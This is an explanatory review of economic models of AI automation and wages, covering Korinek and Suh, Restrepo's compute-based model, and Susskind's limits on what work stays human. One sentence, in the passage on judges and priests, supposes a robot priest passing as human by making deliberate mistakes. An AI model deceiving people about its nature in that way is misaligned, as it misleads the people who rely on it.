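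Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share heads towards zero even though workers keep getting richer. (Korinek and Suh's formal statement gives a labour share of one in this range, which must be a slip, since it contradicts their own growth rates.)

In the second outcome, wages collapse permanently because the complexity of human work has a maximum. Korinek and Suh defend this assumption on the grounds that the human brain has finite computing capacity. When the limit *I* passes that maximum, machines can do every task, and the wage equals *A*, the earnings of a machine, however much people save.

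In the third outcome, wages fall while some tasks still need people. This can happen in an economy that never reaches full automation, if a burst of progress makes many tasks automatable at once. It must happen in any economy that reaches full automation, because before the last task is automated, the required number of machines per worker exceeds any number people could have built. How early it happens depends on how much people have saved.

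### Four simulated scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. Each starts with machines able to do 60.8% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. They chose those two figures to reproduce a labour share of 66%, so the 60.8% is not an estimate of how much real work machines can do. Their dates for full automation are the two ends of the range Geoffrey Hinton guessed for the arrival of AGI.

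| Scenario | Full automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never; the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never; many tasks go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

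With these parameters, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. In the two AGI scenarios, it stays at 0.5 while output eventually grows by 18% a year.

Such a collapse might not make people poor. The model has a single representative household, which earns the wages and also owns all the machines, so it becomes enormously rich even as its wage collapses. The model doesn't include people without savings, who would fare much worse.

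In the fourth scenario, wages recover because people keep building machines after the burst of automation. Eventually there are enough machines to do all the automated work, so people return to the tasks that only they can do, and their pay rises again. Korinek and Suh suggest that some tasks might stay with people for "legal or cultural reasons", so wages in this scenario may recover because of limits on what AI is allowed to do.

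Korinek and Suh also consider what happens if automating the new tasks requires special equipment, such as AI chips, that nobody has built yet. At first the shortage delays the fall in wages, because people keep doing tasks that machines could do. As the chips arrive, wages fall and chip owners earn very high returns. Once chips have replaced everyone on those tasks, further investment raises wages again.

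The race also shows up in a newer and more detailed model that stops well short of full automation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, described three possible paths for the US economy to 2030. In the most extreme one, AI performs 30% of the economy's work by the start of 2030, including about half of what people in management, professional, sales and office jobs did in 2025. They then varied how readily people supply more capital when its earnings rise:

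| Extra capital for each 1% rise in what capital earns | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.3% higher | 9.2% lower |
| 3% (their main assumption) | 32.4% higher | 9.7% higher |
| 6% | 37.2% higher | 18.3% higher |
| Unlimited | 43.3% higher | 30.1% higher |

The AI is the same in every row, so whether the average worker gains or loses depends on how quickly people build data centres and other capital. An expert on AI may know very little about that. The averages also obscure differences between occupations, which Korinek and Suh's main model can't show because everyone in it earns the same wage. Under the main assumption, wages in the exposed occupations end up 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 33.6% higher.

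### Automated research and scarce resources

In the main model, technology *A* improves only through automation. This may overstate the collapse, because the wage falls to *A* and would rise again if *A* rose. Korinek and Suh therefore add a research sector. Research also consists of tasks, and machines take over more of them as the limit *I* rises. More machines then produce more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines.

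If this loop is strong enough, growth keeps accelerating. The condition is

*Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1*

where *Γ* is the share of research tasks that machines can do, *Φ* is the share of production tasks they can do, and *θ* measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. Suppose *θ* is zero, so that it does neither. If machines can do 90% of production tasks, they need to be able to do only a little over 10% of research tasks for growth to take off. Output then reaches infinity in a finite time, which in the simulation comes shortly after year 10. Real output can't do that, but the direction is clear enough. Everyone who owns capital gains, and so do workers, even though their share of income shrinks.

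Better technology might arrive too late for workers whose wages collapse in year 3. In the extreme scenario of the 2026 working paper, AI adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say the gain is this small because research still depends on physical tasks that AI can't do, and because extra research takes decades to have its full effect. They call their estimate a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

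Scarce resources push wages the other way. Korinek and Suh's second extension adds a resource in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or, in the very long run, matter. Each new machine then has less of it to work with and earns less than the last. Eventually people stop adding machines because it no longer pays, while the limit on what machines can do keeps rising. Automation then outpaces the accumulation of machines even if there is no maximum complexity, provided that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero.

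In their simulation, the scarce resource receives 10% of income and everything else follows the business-as-usual scenario. Wages in that scenario would otherwise rise forever, but here they peak after about 10 years, and by year 25 labour is no longer scarce. In the long run the wage settles at *ρ + δ*, the lowest return at which people will maintain their capital. With the values from the main simulations that is 0.14, below the 0.5 in the AGI scenarios.

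Korinek and Suh expect rapid technological progress first and scarcity later, but they didn't build a model that combines the two, so their paper doesn't settle whether wages would be high or low a few decades after full automation. It makes a much stronger case that wages would fall as the economy approaches full automation.

### Which assumption causes the collapse

The model greatly simplifies work by splitting it into separable tasks. It assumes that firms can automate each task separately and that workers can move immediately to any remaining task. Real jobs may be harder to divide. A machine that can do 19 of the 20 steps in a lawyer's home visit saves little if the lawyer has to be in the room for the twentieth. If tasks can't be separated, automation comes later and affects more tasks at once. But AGI in the strict sense can do the twentieth step as well, so separability affects when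 wages fall but not the level they eventually reach.

The same assumption rules out the usual hope that technology will create new work. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old atomistic tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. This argument is plausible once machines can do everything, but less convincing for the years before that. According to historical estimates that Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation in the US between 1947 and 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation over the following thirty years.

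A third simplification is that automation costs nothing to develop and advances on schedule regardless of how much people save. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) makes further automation depend on investment, and examines when income from machines generates enough saving to pay for it. If that is more realistic, an economy that saves little will also automate slowly, which makes an early collapse less likely.

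The main result does not depend on any of these assumptions. In the model, wages collapse permanently because the share of tasks that need a person falls to zero. The brain's finite capacity is a good reason to think that machines could eventually do everything people can, at least if computing power keeps growing, but not that people will let them. Since the model treats legal and technical obstacles alike, a permanent ban can keep wages up after the technical obstacles are gone.

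If the law permanently reserves 10% of tasks for people and machines do the rest, wages can rise a surprising amount. With the values from the main simulations and no scarce resources, people keep building machines until the wage settles at about 13.7, nearly ten times its starting level. Without the law, the wage would be 0.5.

That figure depends heavily on Korinek and Suh's assumption that all tasks are complements. The reserved 10% is so valuable because the economy can't produce anything without it. A law requiring a human signature on every contract might protect wages in this way, since demand for signatures would grow with the number of contracts. A law requiring human judges at flower shows would not, because the economy can grow without flower shows.

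In other models, complementarity doesn't necessarily help workers. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive as they accumulate data. Long-run wages stagnate when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but can grow without limit when substitution is easier. Wages also stagnate in the long run in a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which computing power can do all work.

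In Korinek and Suh's model, a preference for human work, one of Susskind's three limits, has the same effect as a ban on automating it. They call the jobs that society keeps human "nostalgic jobs". With enough of them, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible. But the main model assumes that any worker can fill any of these jobs, so the high pay in them raises everyone's wages. In reality, very few people can be judges, for example. In a version with unequal skills, Korinek and Suh find that workers whom machines have overtaken earn no more than a machine, while the pay of a shrinking group at the top may rise without limit.

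Jobs such as judge and priest may not stay human, either. Korinek and Suh suggest that if AI judges become demonstrably fairer than human ones, it may be hard to justify leaving decisions to people. A robot priest might eventually pass for a human one, perhaps by making a few deliberate mistakes.

Limits on automation also reduce output more over time. Korinek and Suh work out what a government would do in the 20-year AGI scenario if it cared only about wage growth. It would let automation run freely until year 14 and then slow it down, and wages would keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The slowdown reduces output very little at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced.

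## Restrepo's model of an economy where computing power can do all work

Korinek and Suh's model covers the race between automation and capital until machines can do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) focuses on what happens after that. In Restrepo's model, compute can do any kind of work and keeps getting more plentiful. People can still earn a living because the compute that could replace them has other uses, but nearly all of the economy's growth goes to the owners of compute.

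### Human labour plus compute

Restrepo writes the amount of each kind of work that people and machines do between them as

*X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)*

- *ω* is a kind of work, such as drafting wills, and *X(ω)* is how much of it gets done.
- *L(ω)* is the human labour that goes into it.
- *Q(ω)* is the compute that goes into it.
- *α(ω)* is the amount of compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour.

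Suppose it takes 5 units of compute to replace an hour of a lawyer's drafting. Ten hours of human drafting and 100 units of compute then yield 10 + 100/5, or 30 hours' worth of drafts.

Total output is *Y = F(X)*, where *F* combines all the kinds of work. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. At any time the economy has a limited amount of compute, *Q*, to divide among its possible uses.

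If no amount of compute can replace a person at some kind of work, *α* is infinite. Restrepo defines AGI as the know-how that makes *α* finite for all valuable work. A machine that can do everything a person can would qualify even if it took twice as long, or needed an entire data centre to draft one will. AGI in this sense makes it possible, but not necessarily worthwhile, to automate everything. The model's other premise is that compute grows without limit.

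Restrepo includes physical work, assuming that computers can control robots, and treats *Q* as a bundle of compute and energy where necessary. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch. An AI therapist that never tires and is available at any hour might make up for not being human, in which case the need for a human touch only raises *α*. This argument doesn't work for legal limits, because if only licensed people may give therapy, *α* is in effect infinite and the premise of AGI fails.

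### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Bottleneck work is work that must expand for the economy to keep growing. If the amount stays fixed, either growth stops or the value of an extra unit rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include feeding people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, policing, and advancing science.

Supplementary work is work the economy can grow without. Output can rise indefinitely while the amount of this work stays fixed and the value of an extra unit stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples. Of the earlier examples of work reserved by law, signing contracts would be bottleneck work and judging flower shows would be supplementary.

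The examples are only guesses, since the boundary depends on what people in the future will want. Restrepo uses "bottleneck" to mean something the economy needs ever more of, whether or not AI can already do it. In Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast by two economists, Fradkin recalls that people at the conference where Restrepo presented the paper took the word to mean a small step that AI can't do, such as supplying a bank account number.

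### The five results

Restrepo's first result is that AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work. Suppose AI did everything except grow food. The number of farmers is limited, so the food supply would barely change while the supply of everything else grew. Extra food would become more valuable until it was worth more than anything else the same compute could produce, and compute would then be used to grow food. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because in an economy that split work between humans and machines, the amount of machine work would keep growing while the amount of human work stayed fixed. People can still farm, but alongside machines.

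The second result is that some supplementary work may stay entirely human. The economy can grow without more pottery, so extra pots may never become valuable enough to justify using compute to make them. Potters keep their work because there are enough of them, working for low enough pay, that replacing them would waste compute, not because they are especially good at it. If all work is bottleneck work, however, AI does at least some of every kind. Restrepo doesn't estimate how much work would stay entirely human. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the possibility as a prediction, but Restrepo's paper claims only that much of today's work "may never be automated".

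Third, people and compute stop multiplying each other's output and simply add to it. If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

*Y = A [Q + Σ CEU(s) H(s)]*

- *A* is the output that one more unit of compute produces.
- *H(s)* is the number of people with skill *s*.
- *CEU(s)*, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute it takes to replace one of those people in the most compute-intensive work they can do.
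- *Σ* adds up the contributions of all the skills.

Suppose it takes 5 units of compute to replace an hour of a lawyer's drafting and 50 to replace an hour of home visits. The lawyer frees more compute by making visits, so the lawyer's *CEU* is 50 units an hour. Hiring the lawyer for an hour therefore raises output as much as adding 50 units of compute. If people also do supplementary work that AI doesn't do, the formula includes a separate term for it, but output still rises linearly with compute.

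The fourth result follows from the third. A worker's wage approaches *A × CEU(s)*, the value of the compute that would replace them. If a unit of compute produces $2 of output, the lawyer earns $100 an hour. At $120, firms would use compute instead, and at $80 they would compete to hire lawyers until the wage rose. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, because otherwise firms would automate the work.

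In the model, wages don't vanish as compute becomes plentiful, because there is always more bottleneck work for compute to do, so a unit of compute never becomes worthless. Better algorithms don't necessarily lower wages either. If every kind of work suddenly took half as much compute, replacing the lawyer would take 25 units instead of 50, but each unit would produce twice as much, so the wage would still be $100. The lawyer's wage would fall if only legal work became easier to automate.

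Restrepo's fifth result is that the labour share tends to zero. It can't exceed the workforce's share of all the compute in the economy, when the workforce is itself measured in compute:

*labour share ≤ Σ CEU(s) H(s) / [Q + Σ CEU(s) H(s)]*

As an illustration, take 100 workers who are each worth one unit of compute, and let each unit produce one unit of output:

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Wage per worker |
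|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1 |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |

Workers' pay stays the same while total income grows to 50 times its original size, so their share of that income falls by 49 percentage points.

The real economy may be far from the last row. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. Eight billion brains would then have at least 8,000 times the computers' processing power, though the second estimate relies on data from early 2023. Restrepo also cites a long-run limit of 10<sup>54</sup>, which would make the human share negligible. Benzell thinks the labour share will very probably fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but gives it less than a 10% chance of falling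 below 1%.

A falling labour share needn't mean falling pay in the near term, either. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, but the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that total labour income is then almost exactly the same. A falling share also doesn't show that AGI is near. The US share had already fallen to a record low of 52.8%, according to *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (The News International, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that this happened before the AI boom had begun to affect it.

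### Wages before and after AGI

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy with no compute. Suppose workers produced 50 units each before AGI and earn an average of 40 afterwards. Ten typical workers could then move to a "no-AGI zone" and work as people did before. They would produce 500 units, while the rest of the economy would lose only 400. But Restrepo assumes that competition already arranges work to produce as much as possible, so this gain can't exist. The average wage must therefore be at least 50.

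This guarantee covers workers as a group, so lawyers could lose as long as others gained enough. It holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, since people in the zone would otherwise have to compete with the AGI economy for land or minerals. Fradkin calls the idea that people could always rebuild their old economy "a ridiculous argument".

Restrepo's proof is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result that workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay as automation is completed. The proof compares wages with what workers would earn without machines, while Korinek and Suh measure the loss from the higher wage workers earn when automation is only partial. In the earlier illustration with 100 workers and 400 machines, the wage climbs to 4.76 and then drops to 1, which is also what the workers would earn if they had no machines and did every task themselves. The wage therefore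 never falls below the level that Restrepo's proof guarantees. The same is true in Korinek and Suh's main simulations, where the wage of 0.5 after full automation is also what people would earn without any machines.

A guarantee that workers won't earn less than they would without computers is not very comforting, because today's workers already use computers. In their *Discussion* (2025), a formal response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo's proof doesn't show that they would. The three economists also cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages fall when automation takes the more expert tasks.

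### The path of automation

In the first of his two extensions, Restrepo examines the years before AI has taken over all bottleneck work. He assumes that all work is bottleneck work and considers two extremes.

In one scenario, the know-how arrives before there is enough compute to use it. AI takes over an occupation's least compute-intensive tasks first, and workers gradually move to the remaining ones. Their pay declines for a while before it recovers, but total wages rise throughout.

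In the other case, compute is plentiful and firms adopt each new system as soon as someone invents it. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, but they lose it suddenly once AI can do the last of those tasks, because they have no others to move to. Total wages can also fall suddenly.

Lichtenberg thinks the second path looks more like the present, and compares the premium to the high wages of electricians who build data centres. But these electricians are in demand because companies want more compute, which fits the first path at least as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply is tight and that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% during the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says demand for the text AI models process and produce appears to be growing much faster than supply. Both are evidence that compute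 is scarce overall, but an occupation could still suffer a sudden loss if a new system could do its work with little compute. Thompson and colleagues also expect a mixture of the two paths.

### AI in scientific research

In the second extension, some compute goes into research, which raises the productivity of everything else. Restrepo multiplies output by a level of technology, *Z*, and assumes that new ideas become harder to find as *Z* rises. The growth rates approach

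*g<sub>Z</sub> = g<sub>Q</sub>/β* and *g<sub>Y</sub> = g<sub>Q</sub>(1 + 1/β)*

where *g<sub>Q</sub>*, *g<sub>Z</sub>* and *g<sub>Y</sub>* are the growth rates of compute, technology and output, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, technology grows by 10% and output by 30%.

In models of this kind, the number of human researchers limits progress until there is AGI, and then progress depends on compute. Unlike in Korinek and Suh's version with automated research, growth doesn't accelerate towards infinity, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given instead of allowing for buying more compute with extra output.

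Restrepo finds that an economy with too little scientific knowledge for its compute should prioritize research at first. That could delay automation elsewhere, since researchers would be using compute that might otherwise have replaced other workers.

The second extension also changes the result about wages, though Restrepo doesn't discuss this. Technology multiplies what workers produce as well as what compute produces, so the wage becomes *Z × A × CEU(s)* and keeps growing as long as technology (*Z*) improves. In the example, wages grow by 10% a year indefinitely, but output grows by 30% a year, so the labour share still tends to zero.

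### Scarce resources, human work and the supply of compute

Thompson and colleagues object that rare earth minerals and other resources could limit growth even if AI can do all the work. This is a serious problem for Restrepo's guarantee about wages. Suppose production needs land as well as work, and landowners always receive a third of all income. Before AGI, output is 300, of which workers get 200 and landowners 100. The economy then adds compute equivalent to seven more workforces, but no land:

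| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 300 | 1,200 |
| Workers' income | 200 | 100 |
| Landowners' income | 100 | 400 |
| Compute owners' income | 0 | 700 |

Output quadruples and wages halve. These figures are invented, but they follow from a standard production function, *Y = T<sup>1/3</sup>(L + M)<sup>2/3</sup>*, where *T* is land and *M* is compute measured in workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with physical capital in place of land. In its model, more AI lowers wages if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above about 3, and raises them if it is below that. Restrepo's formula for *X(ω)* treats people and compute as perfect substitutes, so their elasticity is far above this threshold.

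Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that income from sources other than compute would rise in any case. In the table, this income rises from 300 to 500. But all the gain goes to landowners, so it helps only workers who own land.

Another objection concerns work that people value because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues doubt, for example, that any amount of compute could replace athletes. They concede that this wouldn't stop growth, because output can keep rising as long as AI can do enough kinds of work. But it could change the result about the labour share. If people always spent 5% of their income on services that only humans could provide, workers would always receive at least 5% of income, and their pay would rise with the economy.

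Restrepo responds in his slides that human performers would have to compete with AI entertainment, and that even an infinitely valued art form would support rising wages only "for a select few". This is a good answer for sport, since millions of people can watch the same match, but it is less convincing for nursing, because a nurse can care for only a few patients at a time. If patients insist on human nurses, or the law requires them, many people could share in the growth.

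Checking AI's work might also remain a human job. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's limited capacity to verify what AI does will hold back growth, and that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because both can share blind spots. In Restrepo's model, verification is another kind of work that a finite amount of compute can do. The disagreement is partly about what AI will be able to do, but a law requiring human checks would make human verification a limit on growth, as Catalini and colleagues predict, however good AI became.

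Thompson and colleagues' last objection is that compute may not keep growing. If it stopped at 900 units in the first illustration, workers would keep 10% of income forever. Thompson and colleagues note that annual improvements in the price-performance of microprocessors slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite an analysis of computer vision which found that employing people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They cite a score of 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 as well, but it dates from August 2025 and is no longer a useful guide to what AI can do.

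So far, compute has grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. But much of the growth came from higher spending. The largest cloud companies' capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025, and the industry's total is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI also finds that growth in capacity additions has slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

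Compute has to grow 99-fold for the labour share in the illustration to fall from 50% to 1%. That would take a little over four years if compute tripled every year, but between 17 and 18 years if it grew by 30% a year. Unless growth stops altogether, slower growth only delays Restrepo's result, though the delay matters a great deal to people who have to earn a living in the meantime.

### Who owns the compute and what they use it for

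In Restrepo's model, AI can do every job, so people's incomes depend on who owns the computing power, and the work left for people depends on what the owners use it for.

Ownership of computing power is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the best-known models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

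Restrepo suggests two ways to spread the income more widely. Governments could tax it to pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns. In the last row of the first illustration, compute earns 9,900 units and workers earn 100, so a 2% tax on compute income would raise 198 units, almost twice what all the workers earn. But Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners' wealth could give them overwhelming political power. Such a tax might then be hard to pass, and workers might not even receive the wages the model predicts.

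Restrepo assumes that compute goes wherever it adds most to output. He imagines it working on fusion energy and defence against asteroids while people still run hotels and perform music. Today its uses are more ordinary. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving its users. The five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. Much of the rest went to other businesses, including for systems that recommend posts and advertisements. By outside estimates, such systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025.

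## Susskind's account of the work left to people, and a survey that tests it

In Restrepo's model, some work is left to people because the compute that could replace them is worth more elsewhere. Daniel Susskind considers other reasons as well. He assumes AGI, which he defines strictly as machines that outdo people at every useful task, and asks what paid work would be left for people.

Susskind thinks economists have been too quick to distinguish between what machines can and can't do. The distinction between routine and non-routine work failed, and he doubts the popular claim that machines struggle with social skills. He assumes instead that machines will keep taking over tasks, unpredictably but without stopping. Near the end of that process, the question of what is left for people replaces the question of what machines can do.

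Susskind argues that three "limits" could leave some tasks to people. Leaving people idle would be inefficient, customers may prefer a person, and there may be tasks that a person morally ought to do. He has doubts about all three.

### Comparative advantage

Susskind calls the efficiency argument the "general equilibrium" limit and borrows it from trade theory. He illustrates it with the footballer Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should leave knitting to others, because every hour of it would take an hour away from football. He would have an absolute advantage in both, meaning that he does both better than anyone else. But his comparative advantage would be in football, because other people give up far less when they knit.

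The same reasoning applies to a law firm that has ten hours of a lawyer's time, ten hours of a machine's time and ten home visits to make. (The figures are made up.)

| | Wills drafted in an hour | Home visits made in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 1 | 1 |
| Machine | 100 | 2 |

The machine is better at both tasks. But it could draft 50 wills in the half hour it spends on a visit, while the lawyer could draft only one in the time a visit takes. If the machine does everything, it spends five hours on visits and drafts 500 wills in the other five, but if the lawyer makes the visits, the machine can draft 1,000. The firm therefore gains by keeping the lawyer, even though the machine is twice as good at making visits.

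The lawyer's pay, however, depends on the price of machine time. Each visit saves half an hour of it, so the firm will pay the lawyer at most half of what a machine costs per hour. If that cost falls from $100 to $4, the most the lawyer can earn falls from $50 an hour to $2. Nobody can live on that, even though the lawyer's comparative advantage hasn't changed. And if insurance and paperwork for the lawyer cost the firm $3 an hour, it will send the machine, because hiring the lawyer would cost more than the $2 of machine time it saves.

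In Restrepo's model, the lawyer earns a steady wage under the same rule because compute never loses its value. Susskind doesn't assume this. In his earlier models, machines crowd people into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. Other economists have built models in which workers do better, but only if the economy keeps creating new tasks that suit people. Korinek compares workers to horses, which still have a comparative advantage over engines at something but lost much of their economic value anyway.

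The comparison with trade also leaves out the cost of living, as Korinek and Juelfs (2022) point out in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. Trade theory takes a country's workers as given and asks how best to use them. It doesn't usually ask whether their work pays for their food. Korinek and Juelfs call labour economically redundant when machines can do any valuable task for less than it costs to keep a person alive. If the cost of the machines halves every two years, this takes

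*2 log<sub>2</sub>(c<sub>m</sub>/c<sub>0</sub>)* years

where *c<sub>m</sub>* is what it costs today to replace a worker in the most expensive kind of work, and *c<sub>0</sub>* is what the worker needs to survive. With *c<sub>m</sub>* at $1 billion and *c<sub>0</sub>* at $1,000, the answer is about 40 years. That is a long time for costs to keep halving, especially the costs of robots, but the starting price is also absurdly high.

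Wages can fall below subsistence even if machines can't do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a person has to press the machines' on-switch every morning. Human labour is indispensable, but one worker can do all that is needed, so everyone else's labour adds almost nothing. The same would be true if machines could press the switch but the law required a person to do it, so reserving an essential task for people protects wages only if the task takes a lot of labour.

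### When customers want a person

Susskind's main example of a preference for people is chess, where audiences care about who is playing as well as how good the moves are. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who had wondered whether anyone would still pay to watch human players if a machine was the best in the world. Kasparov hoped that teams of people and machines would keep the game alive. For a while such teams did beat machines playing alone, but by 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero could beat the strongest chess program after training itself for a day, and it is no longer clear that a person adds anything to a machine's game. Yet by the end of 2022, human chess was more popular than it had been since the Cold War match between Fischer and Spassky in 1972.

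Susskind gives achievement as one reason for this, since spectators like to see people push human limits. Another reason is aesthetic, as when visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a person painted it. Some customers will pay extra for a hand-tailored suit for a similar reason.

Susskind is more sceptical about empathy, which professionals often cite as the reason a machine couldn't replace them. People once valued a friendly cashier or an accountant's personal touch, but many of them now use automated checkouts and tax software, because their aim was to pay for their shopping and file their taxes. He makes an exception for cases where people want the empathy itself. A dying patient may want someone to feel their suffering as well as understand it, and a machine can't feel it unless it is conscious.

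Chess is a favourable case because people play and watch it for its own sake. A will, however, has to hold up in court, so a client who insists on a human drafter when machines are better accepts a greater risk that property goes to the wrong person. Chess also provides very few people with a living.

Experiments on what people will pay offer more direct evidence. The economist Alex Imas describes one in *What will be scarce?*, in which people bid for art prints made with varying amounts of AI. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21%. Imas thinks AI involvement makes an object seem reproducible, however few copies exist. He predicts that as automation makes ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more of their money in a "relational sector", where the person doing the work is part of the product, as in nursing,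 teaching, hospitality and craft work.

The art experiment is little help in predicting demand for nurses, since exclusivity isn't usually why patients want one. Imas has better evidence from household spending. The richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio is much larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. In a comment on the essay, Philip Trammell, who has written about the same question, objects that this doesn't show what everyone will buy once they are that rich. The rich have probably spent more on human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost none of their income on human performers. Trammell's explanation is that inventors kept coming up with other things to buy, a process AI could speed up.

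Susskind himself worries that tastes will change. Some people might prefer a human doctor to a slightly better machine, but few would keep that preference no matter how many more lives the machine saved. People might even come to prefer machine-made work. A future listener might value a machine's music because it draws on far more human experience than any one composer could have.

### Nostalgic jobs

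The "nostalgic jobs" in Korinek and Suh's model are jobs that society chooses to leave to people. According to Korinek and Juelfs, such jobs can survive only if customers can tell a person from a machine, still prefer the person even when the machine is better, and have enough money to pay for a person's work.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Ten families may all want a human nanny, but if their wages have collapsed and they own no machines, they can't afford to hire one. Demand for nostalgic jobs therefore depends on who owns the compute, much as incomes do in Restrepo's model. If a small group owns nearly all of it, the demand for human work will reflect that group's tastes.

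An informal taxonomy from an online forum gives a wider range of reasons why jobs might not be automated. It assumes that AI can outperform people in all cognitive and physical work, but not that such AI is cheap.

| Why a person might keep the job | Examples | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs someone to find out what customers and colleagues want | Software developers, project managers | Customers get used to talking to AI directly |
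| People value human contact | Therapists, nannies, hospice carers | AI becomes very cheap and good company |
| People won't give AI the final say | Judges, legislators, military commanders | AI builds up a long record of good decisions |
| Buyers want a human story behind the work | Memoirists, singers, actors | Buyers stop caring who made it |
| The market is too small, or the physical work too varied, to justify a robot | Violin makers, plumbers, firefighters | Robots get cheaper |

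The taxonomy includes some numbers, such as a guess that 80% to 90% of requests for therapy might go to AI, but no data support them. It is more useful as a reminder that jobs can look equally safe for very different reasons. Cheap robots might threaten a plumber's job but not a judge's, which might depend instead on whether voters trust AI.

Korinek expects most such protections to gradually disappear. In a halfway stage, he says, doctors and lawyers become a "human veneer" for AI. They pass on its diagnosis or advice, knowing that their own judgement would often make it worse. Clients still see a licensed professional, as the law requires, but AI does most of the work.

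### Moral limits and AI judges

Many people believe that a human, not a machine, should sentence a criminal or decide whether to fire a weapon. This differs from preferring a human barista, because people who hold a moral view usually want it to bind everyone. Susskind admits that moral views and preferences can be hard to tell apart in practice. To judge how long a moral limit would last, he asks whether the argument for it is based on the outcome of a task or on how the task is done.

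Objections to AI based on outcomes get weaker as AI improves. If the only objection to an AI judge is that it makes mistakes, the objection no longer holds once the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the philosopher John Tasioulas discusses several legal scholars who think outcomes are what matter. Eugene Volokh would in principle accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Cass Sunstein hopes that AI will remove "noise", such as judges being harsher after their football team loses. The case for AI is strongest where people wait years for a hearing. India has a backlog of 30 million cases, and Brazil has one of 100 million.

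Tasioulas objects that this approach neglects the process by which a judge reaches a decision. He gives three considerations, which he calls explainability, answerability and reciprocity. They aren't equally strong reasons to keep human judges.

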